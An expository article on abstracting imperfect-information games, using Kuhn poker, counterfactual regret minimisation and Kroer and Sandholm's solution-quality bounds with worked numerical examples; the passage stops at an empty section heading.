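# Bounds on what is lost when imperfect-information games are abstracted or discretised

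## Solving a large game by way of a smaller one

In an imperfect-information game, players must act without seeing everything that has happened. Card players do not see each other's hands, and bidders at an auction do not know what the object is worth to their rivals. When two players have exactly opposed interests, algorithms can solve such a game in time polynomial in its size, but some games are still too large to solve directly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker in which a player may bet any number of the chips they hold, has around 10¹⁶⁵ positions. Researchers therefore build a smaller game that resembles the large one, solve it, and play its solution in the large one. They call this game abstraction, and Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, consider it crucial to the programs that outplayed the best humans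 at poker.

Games are also abstracted for reasons other than size. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, adds that some solvers work only on games with finitely many actions, and that anyone who models a real negotiation or auction as a game has already abstracted it. Without a result that relates the coarseness of the model to the quality of its solution, we can infer little about the real situation from that solution.

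### A game small enough to write out

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, uses a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, which only they see. Player one either checks, staking nothing more, or bets one chip. If player one checks, player two can either bet one chip or also check, and if both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player facing a bet either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, and after a call the higher card wins. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

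An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree of moves, with payoffs at the leaves. In this tree, chance, a non-strategic player with fixed probabilities, moves first and selects each of the six possible deals with probability one sixth. Each deal can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 leaves. It also has 24 nodes where a player decides. An information set is a group of these decision nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart and at which the player must therefore act the same way. For example, when player two holds a queen and faces a bet, player one may have the jack or the king, and the nodes for these two cases form one information set. The 24 decision nodes fall into 12 information sets, six for each player.

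Kuhn poker has perfect recall, meaning that the players remember everything they have seen and done. Formally, all nodes in an information set must share the same previous information set of the player who moves there, and the same action taken at it (Kroer, 2022, *Lecture Note 6*). If player one checked and then forgot which card they held, the game would have imperfect recall.

A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set. Specifying one for player one takes six numbers, whereas there are 64 complete plans, each listing one fixed action for every information set. With perfect recall, every random mixture of complete plans has a behavioural strategy that produces the same outcomes, so the shorter description loses nothing.

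Hidden cards also rule out the simplest way to solve a game. When nothing is hidden, one can start at the last decisions, choose the best action at each, and work back to the root. In Kuhn poker, however, whether player two should call with a queen depends on how often player one bets with a jack and with a king, and player one makes those choices in other parts of the tree.

### Equilibrium and distance from it

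A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile, one strategy for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker has many Nash equilibria. In one, player one always checks. If player two then bets, player one calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. After a check, player two always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bluffs with the jack one time in three. Facing a bet, player two calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. Player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand and cannot reduce that loss by changing strategy alone.

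In an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. For two-player zero-sum games there is a related measure, exploitability, which Kim and Sandholm define as an average over the two players. Writing u₁ for player one's expected payoff, the exploitability of a profile (σ₁, σ₂) is

½ · [ max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − min over σ₂′ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂′) ].

Exploitability is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Because it averages the two players' gains from deviating, one player may be able to gain up to 2*e* by deviating from a profile with exploitability *e*.

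Proofs about large trees also need a value for a single information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues use the counterfactual value in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, which is the player's expected payoff at the information set if the player had played to reach it. In the equilibrium above, player one may hold a queen, check and then face a bet. Player two bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so player two has the king with probability 3/4. Calling earns ¼ · 2 − ¾ · 2 = −1, and folding also earns −1, so player one can mix the two. The counterfactual value would still be −1 if player one bet with every queen and so never reached this information set, because the calculation leaves out player one's own probability of reaching it.

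Zinkevich and colleagues built counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, on this quantity. The algorithm plays the game against itself many times. For every action at every information set, it stores a regret, which is how much more counterfactual value the player would have had by always taking that action there, with each round weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead there. It also keeps a running average of the strategies it has played. In the next round it picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or uniformly if there are none. A player's overall regret, the average gain per round that the best fixed strategy would have brought in hindsight, is at most the sum over information sets of the largest positive regret at each. Under CFR, overall regret is at most Δ·n·√A/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, n the number of the player's information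 sets, A the largest number of actions at any of them and T the number of rounds; for Kuhn poker this is about 34/√T. If both players' overall regrets are below ε, each player's best reply to the opponent's average strategy earns less than ε more than the player's average payoff over the rounds played. In a zero-sum game those two average payoffs sum to zero, so the two best-reply payoffs sum to less than 2ε, and the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

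### Shrink, solve, carry back

Sandholm describes abstraction as shrinking the original game to an abstract game, finding an equilibrium or near-equilibrium of the abstract game, and mapping the strategy back to the original. The last step has often been the least examined. According to *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, much of the earlier work simply used the abstract game's strategy in the original game, in the hope that it would be close to an equilibrium there too.

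Information abstraction merges situations so that a player must act the same way in all of them. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) defines it as making the information sets coarser while leaving the tree and payoffs unchanged. Suppose that in Kuhn poker each player sees a jack or queen only as "low" but can still recognise a king. This reduces the number of information sets from twelve to eight. The abstract game has a simple equilibrium in which both players check with every card, except that player two bets with a king after a check. Facing any bet, both players fold a low card and call with a king.

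Carrying it back is easy here, since the player does with the jack and with the queen whatever the small game prescribed for "low". The trouble shows in player one's expected payoffs for the opening move against this opponent:

| Card held | Check | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −½ |
| Queen | 0 | −½ |
| "Low" (jack or queen, equally likely) | −½ | −½ |
| King | +1 | +1 |

A player who sees only "low" gains nothing by betting, because the bet wins with the jack and loses the same amount with the queen. A player who can tell the two cards apart bluffs with the jack and gains half a chip whenever they hold it, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. Player two can gain the same amount by bluffing with the jack after a check. So an exact equilibrium of the abstract game has exploitability 1/6 in the original, three times what player one loses per hand under correct play.

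The abstract game has other equilibria, and their exploitability in the original game varies. In one of them, player one plays as before, while player two, with a low card, bets after a check one third of the time and calls a bet one third of the time. In the original game, player one then has no profitable deviation, but player two can still gain 1/6 by bluffing only with the jack. Exploitability falls to 1/12, but the profile is still no better than a 1/6-Nash equilibrium.

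Action abstraction removes or merges available moves. Deleting player one's opening bet from Kuhn poker leaves the game's value to player one at −1/18, because always checking was already part of an equilibrium. Player one's optimal strategies in the abstract game are also optimal in the original. However, the abstract solution doesn't specify how player two should answer an opening bet, which a real opponent can make. Poker programs treat a move outside the abstract game as if it were one of the moves inside it, which Sandholm called "a significant weakness in the current paradigm".

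Merging moves avoids the gap. If Kuhn poker allowed bets of 1 chip and 1.01 chips, a single abstract action could represent both. A lifted strategy is a strategy for the original game that gives each group of merged actions the same total probability as its abstract action. If the abstract strategy bets with probability one third, the probabilities of the two real bets must add up to one third, but the player can divide it between them in any way. If a bet can take any value in an interval, a finite abstract game can include only some of those values, and this is called discretisation.

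### Merging deals that differ only by suit

An abstraction is lossless if every equilibrium of the abstract game gives an equilibrium of the original when carried back, and lossy otherwise. Merging the jack with the queen is lossy. A lossless example is Kuhn poker with each of the three cards in both hearts and spades, where equal ranks split the pot and the abstraction ignores suits. The queen of hearts and the queen of spades beat the same ranks, and each leaves two jacks, two kings and one queen in the deck. If the opponent ignores suits, every action has the same expected payoff with either queen, so some best reply ignores suits as well. An equilibrium of the game with suits hidden is therefore still an equilibrium when players can see them. Ignoring suits reduces the game from 30 deals and 24 information sets to nine deals by rank and twelve information sets.

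Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*, turned this observation into a theorem and an algorithm. Their games can have any number of players, all of whom observe every action, and the hidden information comes as ordered signals, such as poker hands. They defined a relation called the ordered game isomorphism, which treats two signals as equivalent if swapping them makes no strategic difference. They proved that after any number of merges of equivalent signals, a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game can easily be converted into one of the original game.

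Their algorithm, GameShrink, finds all these merges. It works on the signal tree, which records how information is revealed, such as by dealing cards, but leaves out the betting. For three-card Kuhn poker, the signal tree has ten nodes and the game tree has 55. GameShrink compares branches of the signal tree and merges those that lead to the same payoffs at corresponding leaves. Its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes in the signal tree, up to logarithmic factors.

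The main demonstration was on Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial poker game in which two players each have one private card and share two public cards. Its game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Lossless abstraction shrank the game enough to solve it, and the resulting equilibrium strategies include bluffs and check-raises much like those of experienced players.

Four suits can be rearranged in 24 ways, so merging deals that differ only by suit can reduce the number of information sets by at most a factor of 24. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, it reduces the number from about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹³, a factor of 23. Zinkevich and colleagues needed a far smaller game, so they sorted card sequences into ten groups per round by a measure of how likely the hand was to win, with a bonus for hands whose prospects varied more. This left 57 million information sets, but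 the hands in each group were now similar rather than equivalent.

The choice of groups matters a good deal. Kim and Sandholm tested this on a version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Using more groups generally made the strategy less exploitable in the original game when they grouped cards of neighbouring rank, but did not help when they assigned cards to groups at random.

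For limit Texas hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues could compute exploitability only inside their abstract game. It was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. They warned that this figure measures how well CFR solved the abstract game and does not limit losses to an opponent who uses distinctions the abstraction removed. The low-card version of Kuhn poker shows how much exploitability can differ between the abstract and original games. Refining the abstraction does not reliably help, because a finer abstraction can give a worse strategy than a coarser one. A solution-quality bound would address this by using the differences between the two games to calculate a proved upper limit on ε, the most a player can gain by deviating from the lifted strategy in the original game.

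## The loss bound for games in which players forget nothing

In *Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2014), Kroer and Sandholm proved a solution-quality bound for extensive-form games with perfect recall. It applies to any number of players, and the game need not be zero-sum. The bound depends on how far the payoffs and chance probabilities in the abstract game differ from those in the original. Anyone who has both games written out can measure these differences before solving either one.

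### Matching the two games

Measuring the differences first requires matching parts of the original game to parts of the abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm do this with three maps. The map f takes each original information set to an abstract information set, h takes each node to an abstract node, and g takes each action to an abstract action.

In one version of Kuhn poker, player one may open with a bet of 1 chip or 1.01 chips. If the abstract game has only the bet of 1, g maps both bets to it. When player one has a king, player two has a queen and player one has just bet 1.01, h maps that node to the one with the same cards after a bet of 1. Player two sees the size of the bet, so the original game has two information sets in which player two holds a queen and faces a bet, and f maps both to a single abstract one. The abstraction reduces the number of information sets from 15 to 12 and the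 number of leaves from 42 to 30.

The maps must be consistent with each other. If a node lies in information set I, its image must lie in f(I). If action a leads from one node to another, g(a) must lead from the first node's image to the second's. Every node, information set and action in the abstract game must also be the image of something in the original. An abstraction can therefore merge two branches only if their subtrees match move for move, with the same player acting at each step.

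The low-card version of Kuhn poker, in which players cannot tell a jack from a queen, fits this scheme if we write it as a smaller tree. The six deals become three: both players have a low card, only player one has the king, or only player two has it. When both players have low cards at a showdown, each player's payoff in the abstract game is zero, the average of winning with the queen and losing with the jack.

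### Dividing probability between merged actions

Sandholm and Singh, in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, introduced lifted strategies in 2012 for games in which players can see the current state. For games with information sets, a strategy σ in the original game is a lifted version of the abstract strategy σ′ if, at every information set I and for every abstract action a′,

Σ σ(I, a) over all actions a with g(a) = a′ equals σ′(f(I), a′).

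When players have hidden information, dividing that probability carelessly between the original actions can lead to large losses. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player one always opens with a bet when holding the king, bets one time in three with the jack, and never bets with the queen. Player two, holding the queen and facing a bet, calls one time in three. The bet comes from a king three times as often as from a jack, which again makes calling and folding equally good.

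Suppose player one lifts this strategy by betting 1.01 with the king and 1 with the jack. The total probability of betting with each card is unchanged, so this is a lifted strategy, but the size of the bet reveals the card. With the queen, player two can fold to the larger bet and call the smaller one. This earns about 0.17 chips per hand more than calling either bet one time in three, although no payoff in the abstract game is off by more than 0.01.

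Kroer and Sandholm exclude such cases by requiring the lifted strategy to be undivided. A lifted strategy is undivided if, leaving chance aside, the nodes in an original information set have the same relative likelihood as their images in the abstract one. Player one could meet this requirement by always betting 1, or by choosing 1.01 for the same fraction of their bets with every card. A bet of either size would then come from a king three times out of four, as in the abstract game.

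The requirement is stricter than necessary. According to *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015), the 2014 proof uses the requirement only to show that the probabilities of nodes within an information set differ between the two games by no more than the chance error. Any other way of mapping a strategy back works if it keeps the probabilities that close.

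### Payoff error and chance error

The payoff error for player i starts at the leaves and works up to the root:

- At a leaf z, it is the difference |u_i(z) − u′_i(h(z))| between the original payoff and the payoff at the abstract leaf.
- At a node where a player moves, it is the largest payoff error among the nodes directly below.
- At a node where chance moves, it is the sum of the payoff errors directly below, each multiplied by its probability in the original game.

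The value at the root is ε^R_i. The maximum is necessary because the bound must hold whatever the players do. An average is enough for chance moves because their probabilities are known.

In the low-card game, payoffs differ only when one player holds a jack and the other a queen. The difference is 1 chip if both players check, 2 chips after a call, and nothing after a fold. Each of these two deals therefore has a payoff error of 2. Together they have probability 1/3, and the other four deals have no payoff error, so ε^R_i = 2/3.

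Chance error arises in two places. At a chance node, it is the difference between the probability of each abstract outcome and the total probability of the original outcomes that map to it, added up over the abstract outcomes. At an information set, it concerns what the player should believe about where they are. Write σ₀(s) for the probability that chance's moves lead to node s, leaving out the players' choices, and σ₀(I) for the sum of this over the nodes in I. With σ₀′ for the same quantities in the abstract game, the chance error at I is

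ε⁰_I = Σ over s′ in f(I) of | σ₀′(s′)/σ₀′(f(I)) − Σ σ₀(s)/σ₀(I) |,

where the inner sum covers the nodes s in I that map to s′.

In the low-card game, a player with a jack is equally likely to face a queen or a king. In the abstract game, a player with a low card is equally likely to face another low card or a king. The chance error at this information set is zero, as it is everywhere else in that game.

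Kroer and Sandholm allow a node to map to several abstract nodes, because some harmless abstractions would otherwise appear to have a chance error. One example is Kuhn poker with a jack of hearts, a jack of spades and a king, where the abstract game merges the two branches in which player one holds a jack but keeps two branches below player one's king, one for each jack that player two may receive. Player two's abstract information set for holding a jack then has three nodes. Player one has the other jack with probability 1/2, and the two nodes where player one has the king have probability 1/4 each. In the original game, player two knows which jack they hold, so their information set has only two nodes, each with probability 1/2. If the node where player one has the king could map to only one of the two corresponding abstract nodes, the chance error would be 1/2, even though the suits make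 no difference to play. Splitting that node's probability equally between the two abstract nodes makes the probabilities match exactly.

### The theorem

Kroer and Sandholm's Theorem 4.2 is about a Nash equilibrium of the abstract game and any undivided lifted strategy profile made from it. In the original game, this profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = max over players i of [ 2ε^R_i + Σ_{j∈H_i} ε⁰_j W + 2 Σ_{j∈H₀} ε⁰_j W ].

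Heights in the tree are counted upwards from the leaves. H_i is the set of heights at which player i moves, and H₀ is the set at which chance moves. ε⁰_j is the largest chance error at height j, taken over information sets if a player moves there and over chance nodes if chance does. W is the largest payoff at any leaf after adding a constant to all payoffs so that none is negative. The constant affects W but not anyone's incentives, so it makes sense to choose the one that makes the lowest payoff zero.

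If all the errors are zero, ε is also zero and the abstraction is lossless. In the Kuhn game with two bet sizes, the payoff error is 0.01 and there is no chance error, so neither player can gain more than 0.02 chips per hand by deviating from an undivided lifted equilibrium. By comparison, player two could gain 0.17 chips per hand when the bet revealed player one's card.

For the low-card game the bound is 2 × 2/3, or 4/3 of a chip per hand. The most either player can gain against the equilibria worked out for that game is 1/6 of a chip. The bound has no practical use here, because a player can limit the loss to one chip per hand by never putting in more than the compulsory first chip. Much of the gap comes from taking the maximum at the players' nodes, which sets the payoff error at the 2 chips at stake after a call, even though nobody calls with a low card in the simple equilibrium of the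 abstract game.

The payoff error enters only through differences in final payoffs, however many decisions the players make, but the chance terms also grow with the length of the game because they add up over the heights of the tree. If a player moves at eight heights and chance at four, and the chance error is 0.01 at each, the chance terms come to 0.16 W, or 16 per cent of the range of payoffs.

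### A guess among three states

Suppose chance picks one of three equally likely states and a player must guess whether it is state 1 without seeing it. Guessing "state 1" gives a payoff of 10 if correct and 0 otherwise. Guessing "not state 1" gives 10 in state 2, 9.7 in state 3 and 0 in state 1. The abstract game merges state 3 into state 2 and uses state 2's payoffs for both. The payoffs of the merged states differ by at most 0.3, and W is 10.

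The payoff error is ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1. If the merged state keeps the combined probability of ⅔, all the chance errors are zero and the bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

A designer might instead delete state 3 and make the remaining two states equally likely. The first state then has probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the second has 1/2 instead of 2/3. The chance error at chance's move is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The player's single information set contains all the states, so it has the same error of 1/3. The bound becomes

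0.2 + ⅓ × 10 + 2 × ⅓ × 10 = 10.2.

No payoff in the game exceeds 10, so this bound is useless.

| | Merged state has probability 2/3 | Merged state has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance error at chance's move | 0 | 1/3 |
| Chance error at the information set | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bound on the loss | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Largest actual loss | 0 | about 3.2 |

Solving the abstract games gives the actual losses. If the merged state has probability 2/3, the player guesses "not state 1", which is also correct play in the original game. If the probabilities are equal, both guesses earn 5, so an equilibrium strategy may always guess "state 1". That strategy earns 3.33 in the original game, while guessing "not state 1" earns 6.57.

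Small errors in probability can raise the bound considerably. Moving one percentage point of probability from the merged state to the other one creates a chance error of 0.02 and increases the bound from 0.2 to 0.8. The same error can also enter the bound more than once. If the player had to make a second decision without learning anything about the state, H_i would include another height with a chance error of 1/3, and the bound of 10.2 would rise to about 13.5. An abstraction that removes a branch below a chance node should therefore add that branch's probability to the branch that replaces it.

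The bound is this large partly because the 2014 theorem uses the largest chance error at each height. In their 2015 paper, Kroer and Sandholm note that a small change to the proof allows the expected error to be used instead. For example, if W is 10, the players reach an information set with a chance error of 1/3 once in a hundred games, and the other information sets at that height have no chance error, then the contribution from that height falls from 3.33 to 0.033. But the expected error depends on how the players play, so the bound no longer depends only on the two games.

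### Why the payoff error counts twice

Suppose a player has two actions, worth 0 and 0.2, and the abstract game merges them into one action worth 0.1. The payoff error is 0.1. A lifted strategy may divide probability between the two actions in any way, so the player may always take the worse one and lose 0.2 relative to the better one. The abstract payoff was 0.1 too high for the action taken and 0.1 too low for the alternative. In general, a deviation may earn more in the original game than in the abstract game, and the lifted strategy may earn less. The proof bounds these two gaps separately and adds the bounds.

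The lifted strategy is the easier of the two. Take any abstract strategy profile, whether or not it is an equilibrium, and compare its expected payoffs with those of a lifted version. At the leaves, they differ by at most the payoff error. At a node where a player moves, each group of merged actions has the same total probability in both games, so the gap is no larger than the largest gap directly below. At a node where chance moves, the probabilities may differ as well, which adds at most ε⁰_j W because no payoff exceeds W. For player i, the expected payoffs of the abstract profile and its lifted version therefore differ at the root by at most

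ε^R_i + Σ_{j∈H₀} ε⁰_j W.

Sandholm and Singh had already used this kind of comparison in 2012 and called it the key insight of their analysis, because it holds for every strategy profile and so needs no reasoning about equilibria.

A deviation in the original game may have no counterpart in the abstract game. In the low-card game, for example, the profitable deviation is to bluff with the jack but not the queen, which no abstract strategy can do. The proof therefore has to work through the deviating player's information sets one at a time, from the last decisions to the first. This is possible because, under perfect recall, the player's information sets form a tree of their own.

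The value of an information set I to player i can then be written in terms of what comes next:

V_i(I) = Σ_a σ(I, a) · [ Σ_J π₋ᵢ(J | I, a) V_i(J) + Σ_z π₋ᵢ(z | I, a) u_i(z) ].

Here J ranges over the information sets at which player i may move next, and z over the leaves that play may reach before player i's next move. The probabilities π₋ᵢ are those of the moves made by chance and the other players. V_i is the counterfactual value, which is calculated as if player i had played to reach I.

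Suppose that the deviating player takes action a at I. Suppose also that, at every later information set J, we already have a limit on how far the deviation's value exceeds the equilibrium's value at f(J) in the abstract game. The step from J up to I goes as follows:

1. Replace each V_i(J) by the abstract equilibrium's value at f(J) plus the limit for J, and each leaf payoff by the abstract payoff plus the payoff error.
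2. Replace the original probabilities of reaching each J and z by the abstract ones. The player's beliefs about where they are in I may be wrong by ε⁰_I, which costs at most ε⁰_I W. Every chance move before the player's next turn can add another ε⁰_j W. The other players' moves add nothing, because they use an undivided lifted strategy.
3. What remains is the value, in the abstract game, of taking g(a) at f(I) and following the equilibrium afterwards. If the equilibrium strategy is optimal at f(I), this cannot exceed the equilibrium's own value there.

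This gives a limit at I of the same kind as the limits at the later information sets. Repeating the step up to the root shows that the deviation earns at most

ε^R_i + Σ_{j∈H_i} ε⁰_j W + Σ_{j∈H₀} ε⁰_j W

more than the equilibrium earns in the abstract game. Adding the limit on how far the lifted strategy can fall short gives the theorem. The errors at the player's own information sets appear only once because the comparison for the lifted strategy goes node by node and never needs the player's beliefs.

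The three-state example with equal probabilities shows both gaps. The abstract equilibrium earns 5. Deviating to "not state 1" earns 6.57 in the original game, which is 1.57 more, and the lifted strategy earns 3.33, which is 1.67 less. The two gaps add up to the loss of about 3.2.

Step 3 requires the equilibrium strategy to be optimal at f(I) even if the player would never normally get there. An ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee this, so Kroer and Sandholm first prove the result for a self-trembling equilibrium, which is also optimal at information sets that a player could reach by their own mistakes alone. The step also needs exact optimality, and an approximate equilibrium may be far from optimal at rarely reached information sets, because mistakes there hardly affect the overall payoff. The 2014 theorem therefore covers only exact equilibria of the abstract game, although solvers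 such as CFR produce approximate ones. Kroer and Sandholm proved the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the abstract game in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018).

### How much slack the bound has

Kroer and Sandholm showed in 2014 that the payoff part of the bound is tight, meaning that some games have a loss of exactly 2ε^R. The choice between actions worth 0 and 0.2 is one example. So no theorem that uses only the payoff error as they define it can have a factor smaller than two.

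For chance error they showed that the bound is tight to within a factor of six. The three-state example comes within a factor of three if states 2 and 3 have identical payoffs, since the bound is then 10 and the loss 10/3. A factor of two comes from how chance error is measured. Only 1/6 of the probability has moved from one state to another, but the error is 1/3 because the definition adds the shortfall in one state to the excess in the other. The remaining factor of 3/2 comes from counting the error three times when there are only two gaps. The limit on the deviation includes the error both at chance's move and at the information set, but in this game the player reaches the information set in every state, so the probability of reaching it is exact in the abstract game.

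A bound is tight if the loss reaches it in the worst game for given errors. In other games the loss can be far smaller than the bound, as it is in the low-card game. Later work by Kroer and Sandholm tightens the 2014 result by keeping several expectations where the earlier proof took a maximum at each step.

### The earlier bound for stochastic games

Sandholm describes his 2012 work with Singh as the first general framework for lossy abstraction with bounds, but it covers only stochastic games. In a stochastic game, the players see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously and receive payoffs. Chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the state and the actions. Sandholm and Singh considered games that last a fixed number of steps, and allowed abstractions to merge both states and actions.

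Their error terms are much like the later ones. With j steps left, the reward error ε^R_j is the largest difference between an original payoff and the corresponding abstract payoff. The transition error ε^T_j compares the probabilities of moving to each abstract state and adds the differences. With k steps left, the values of a lifted profile and its abstract version differ by at most

f_k = Σ_{j=1}^{k} ε^R_j + Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} W_j ε^T_{j+1},

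where W_j is the largest value the abstract profile gives any player with j steps left. Their theorem states that no player can gain more than 2k·f_k by deviating from a lifted equilibrium.

This bound grows with the cube of the game's length. The sum f_k can grow with the square of the length, because a longer game has more transitions where errors can occur and each error affects a larger remaining payoff. The theorem then multiplies this sum by 2k. In the 2014 theorem's bound for the same kind of game, the chance terms grow only with the square of the length, because both W and the number of chance moves grow in proportion to the length.

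For example, a game might have ten steps, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a reward error of 0.01 at each step, and a transition error of 0.001 at each of the nine transitions. If W_j takes its largest possible value, j, then f₁₀ is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, and the 2012 bound is 20 × 0.145 = 2.9. In the extensive-form version, all payoffs arrive at the leaves, so the payoff error is at most 0.1 and W is 10. The players observe every past state, so their information sets add no chance error. The 2014 bound is 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.38.

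The 2012 result has an extra factor of k because Sandholm and Singh compare the deviation with the lifted strategy in the original game at every step of the induction, so they pass from the original game to the abstract one and back each time. In the argument for extensive-form games, the deviation is compared with the abstract equilibrium at every step, and the proof returns to the original game only once, at the root.

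Sandholm and Singh also sketched an extension to games that never end, where the weight given to payoffs is multiplied by a fraction γ at each step. If an abstraction covers only the first L steps, later steps add at most γ^L R/(1 − γ) to the possible gain from deviating, where R is the range of payoffs at a single step. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and L = 50, that is about 0.05.

Neither bound guarantees that a finer abstraction is better. Sandholm and Singh illustrate this with an attacker who chooses between locations A and B, and a defender who can guard A, guard B or stand between them. The defender gets 2 for guarding the right location, 0 for guarding the wrong one and 1 for standing between them, and the attacker gets 2 minus the defender's payoff. Suppose the abstract game lets the attacker choose only A. The defender then guards A, and in the original game the attacker can gain 2 by switching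 to B. If the abstract game also removes the defender's option of guarding A, the defender stands between the locations, which is an equilibrium strategy in the original game. The coarser abstraction therefore gives the defender a better strategy. The bound is 4 in both cases, because mapping an attack on B to an attack on A can change a payoff by 2, and a bound of 4 is no use when the largest payoff is 2. The bound does limit how much a player can lose by using the strategy from a finer abstraction, but that limit is small only when the errors are small.

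The 2012 argument does not carry over directly to games with hidden information. In a stochastic game, once the other players' strategies are fixed, a player can work out the best reply separately at each state. As Sandholm points out, a player at an information set must choose one action for all its nodes, so how good that action is depends on how likely each node is. This is why the 2014 bound has a separate term for the chance error at a player's own information sets. Sandholm and Singh also start from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium from every state onwards, including states that normal play never reaches. Starting from such an equilibrium is of little help in Kuhn poker, where no part of the tree after the deal forms a game of its own, because each player's information sets connect different deals.

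## Why the proof uses an equilibrium refinement

Each step in the proof of the 2014 bound requires the abstract equilibrium to be optimal at the information set in question. But a Nash equilibrium may prescribe terrible moves at information sets that the player's own strategy avoids, because those moves don't reduce the player's expected payoff.

In Kuhn poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy for player one can always bet first with the king and still prescribe folding the king to a bet after a check, because that situation never arises. After a check, player two bets with the jack one time in three and never with the queen, so if player one did check a king and face a bet, player two would have the jack. Calling would win 2 chips, and folding would lose 1.

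If the abstract game is an exact copy of the original, all the errors are zero, so the bound should be zero too. But at this information set the best deviation earns 3 chips more than the equilibrium strategy. If player one checks with a king, the cards and player two's bluff lead to this set with probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. The induction would therefore carry 3 × 1/18 = 1/6 of a chip up to the root, although neither player can gain by deviating.

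### Allowing for one's own mistakes

A refinement is a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that excludes some of the less sensible equilibria. Kroer and Sandholm introduced one for this proof, the self-trembling equilibrium. Write π₋ᵢ(I) for the probability that the moves of chance and the players other than i lead to information set I. A strategy profile σ is a self-trembling equilibrium if

1. it is a Nash equilibrium, and
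2. at every information set I of every player i with π₋ᵢ(I) > 0, no other strategy for player i would give a higher counterfactual value V_i(I) while the other players keep to σ.

The player allows for their own mistakes but assumes that opponents make none. Folding the king violates the second condition, because π₋₁(I) is 1/18 and calling is worth 2, while folding is worth −1.

The second condition adds nothing at information sets that a player's own strategy reaches with positive probability, since an improvement there would raise the player's overall payoff. It also does not restrict play at information sets that the opponents' strategies never reach, but the proof doesn't need it to, because a player cannot reach those sets by deviating alone.

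### Repairing the equilibrium inside the proof

The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium of the abstract game, including those that are not self-trembling. To get from one to the other, the proof changes the moves that cause the trouble. A tree with one player and two decisions is enough to show how. The player can stop, or continue and then go left or right:

| Play | Abstract payoff | Original payoff |
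|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Continue, then left | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Continue, then right | 0 | 0 |

The payoff error is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. One equilibrium strategy in the abstract game is to stop, and to go right if play continues anyway. At the second decision, this strategy has an abstract value of 0, while going left earns 4.0 in the original game. This difference of 4 is unrelated to the payoff error.

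If the abstract strategy plays "left" instead of "right", the excess at the second decision is 4.0 − 3.9 = 0.1. At the first decision, continuing can earn at most 3.9 + 0.1 in the original game and stopping at most 4.0 + 0.1, so no deviation earns more than 0.1 above the abstract equilibrium's payoff of 4. The lifted strategy stops and earns at least 4 − 0.1, so the player can gain at most 0.2 by deviating. The actual gain is 0.1, whether the strategy plays "left" or "right" at the second decision.

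The same repair works in any finite game with perfect recall. It starts from a Nash equilibrium of the abstract game and changes the strategy of one player i at the information sets that chance and the other players would allow i to reach but that i's own strategy avoids. Working from the last of these sets to the first, it replaces i's moves with best replies to the other players' strategies.

The repair does not change player i's payoff in the abstract game, because play never reaches the changed moves. It also does not change the lifted strategy's payoff in the original game, because if an abstract action has probability zero, so does every original action that maps to it. The payoff from player i's best deviation in the original game depends only on the other players' strategies, which the repair does not change. Player i's gain from deviating is this payoff minus the lifted strategy's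 payoff, so a bound proved for the repaired equilibrium also holds for the unrepaired one.

Player i's new moves don't give any opponent a reason to deviate from the repaired equilibrium, because player i's strategy still avoids the changed information sets whatever a single opponent does. In Kuhn poker, player two can't make player one check with a king, so whether player one would then fold or call doesn't affect player two.

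The proof in Kroer and Sandholm (2016), *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, uses the same approach. It starts from any Nash equilibrium σ and defines a strategy σ^ST that equals σ except at those of a player's information sets that the other players' strategies would reach but the player's own strategy would not. At those sets, σ^ST maximises the player's payoff. The proof then applies the bound for self-trembling play and uses the fact that σ and σ^ST have the same value at the root.

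If a solver returns the equilibrium that folds the king, the bound holds for that equilibrium without modification, so nobody has to compute σ^ST or find out which moves it would change. But the repair works only for exact equilibria, because replacing bad moves at information sets that the player reaches, even rarely, would change the player's payoff.

### How it compares with other refinements

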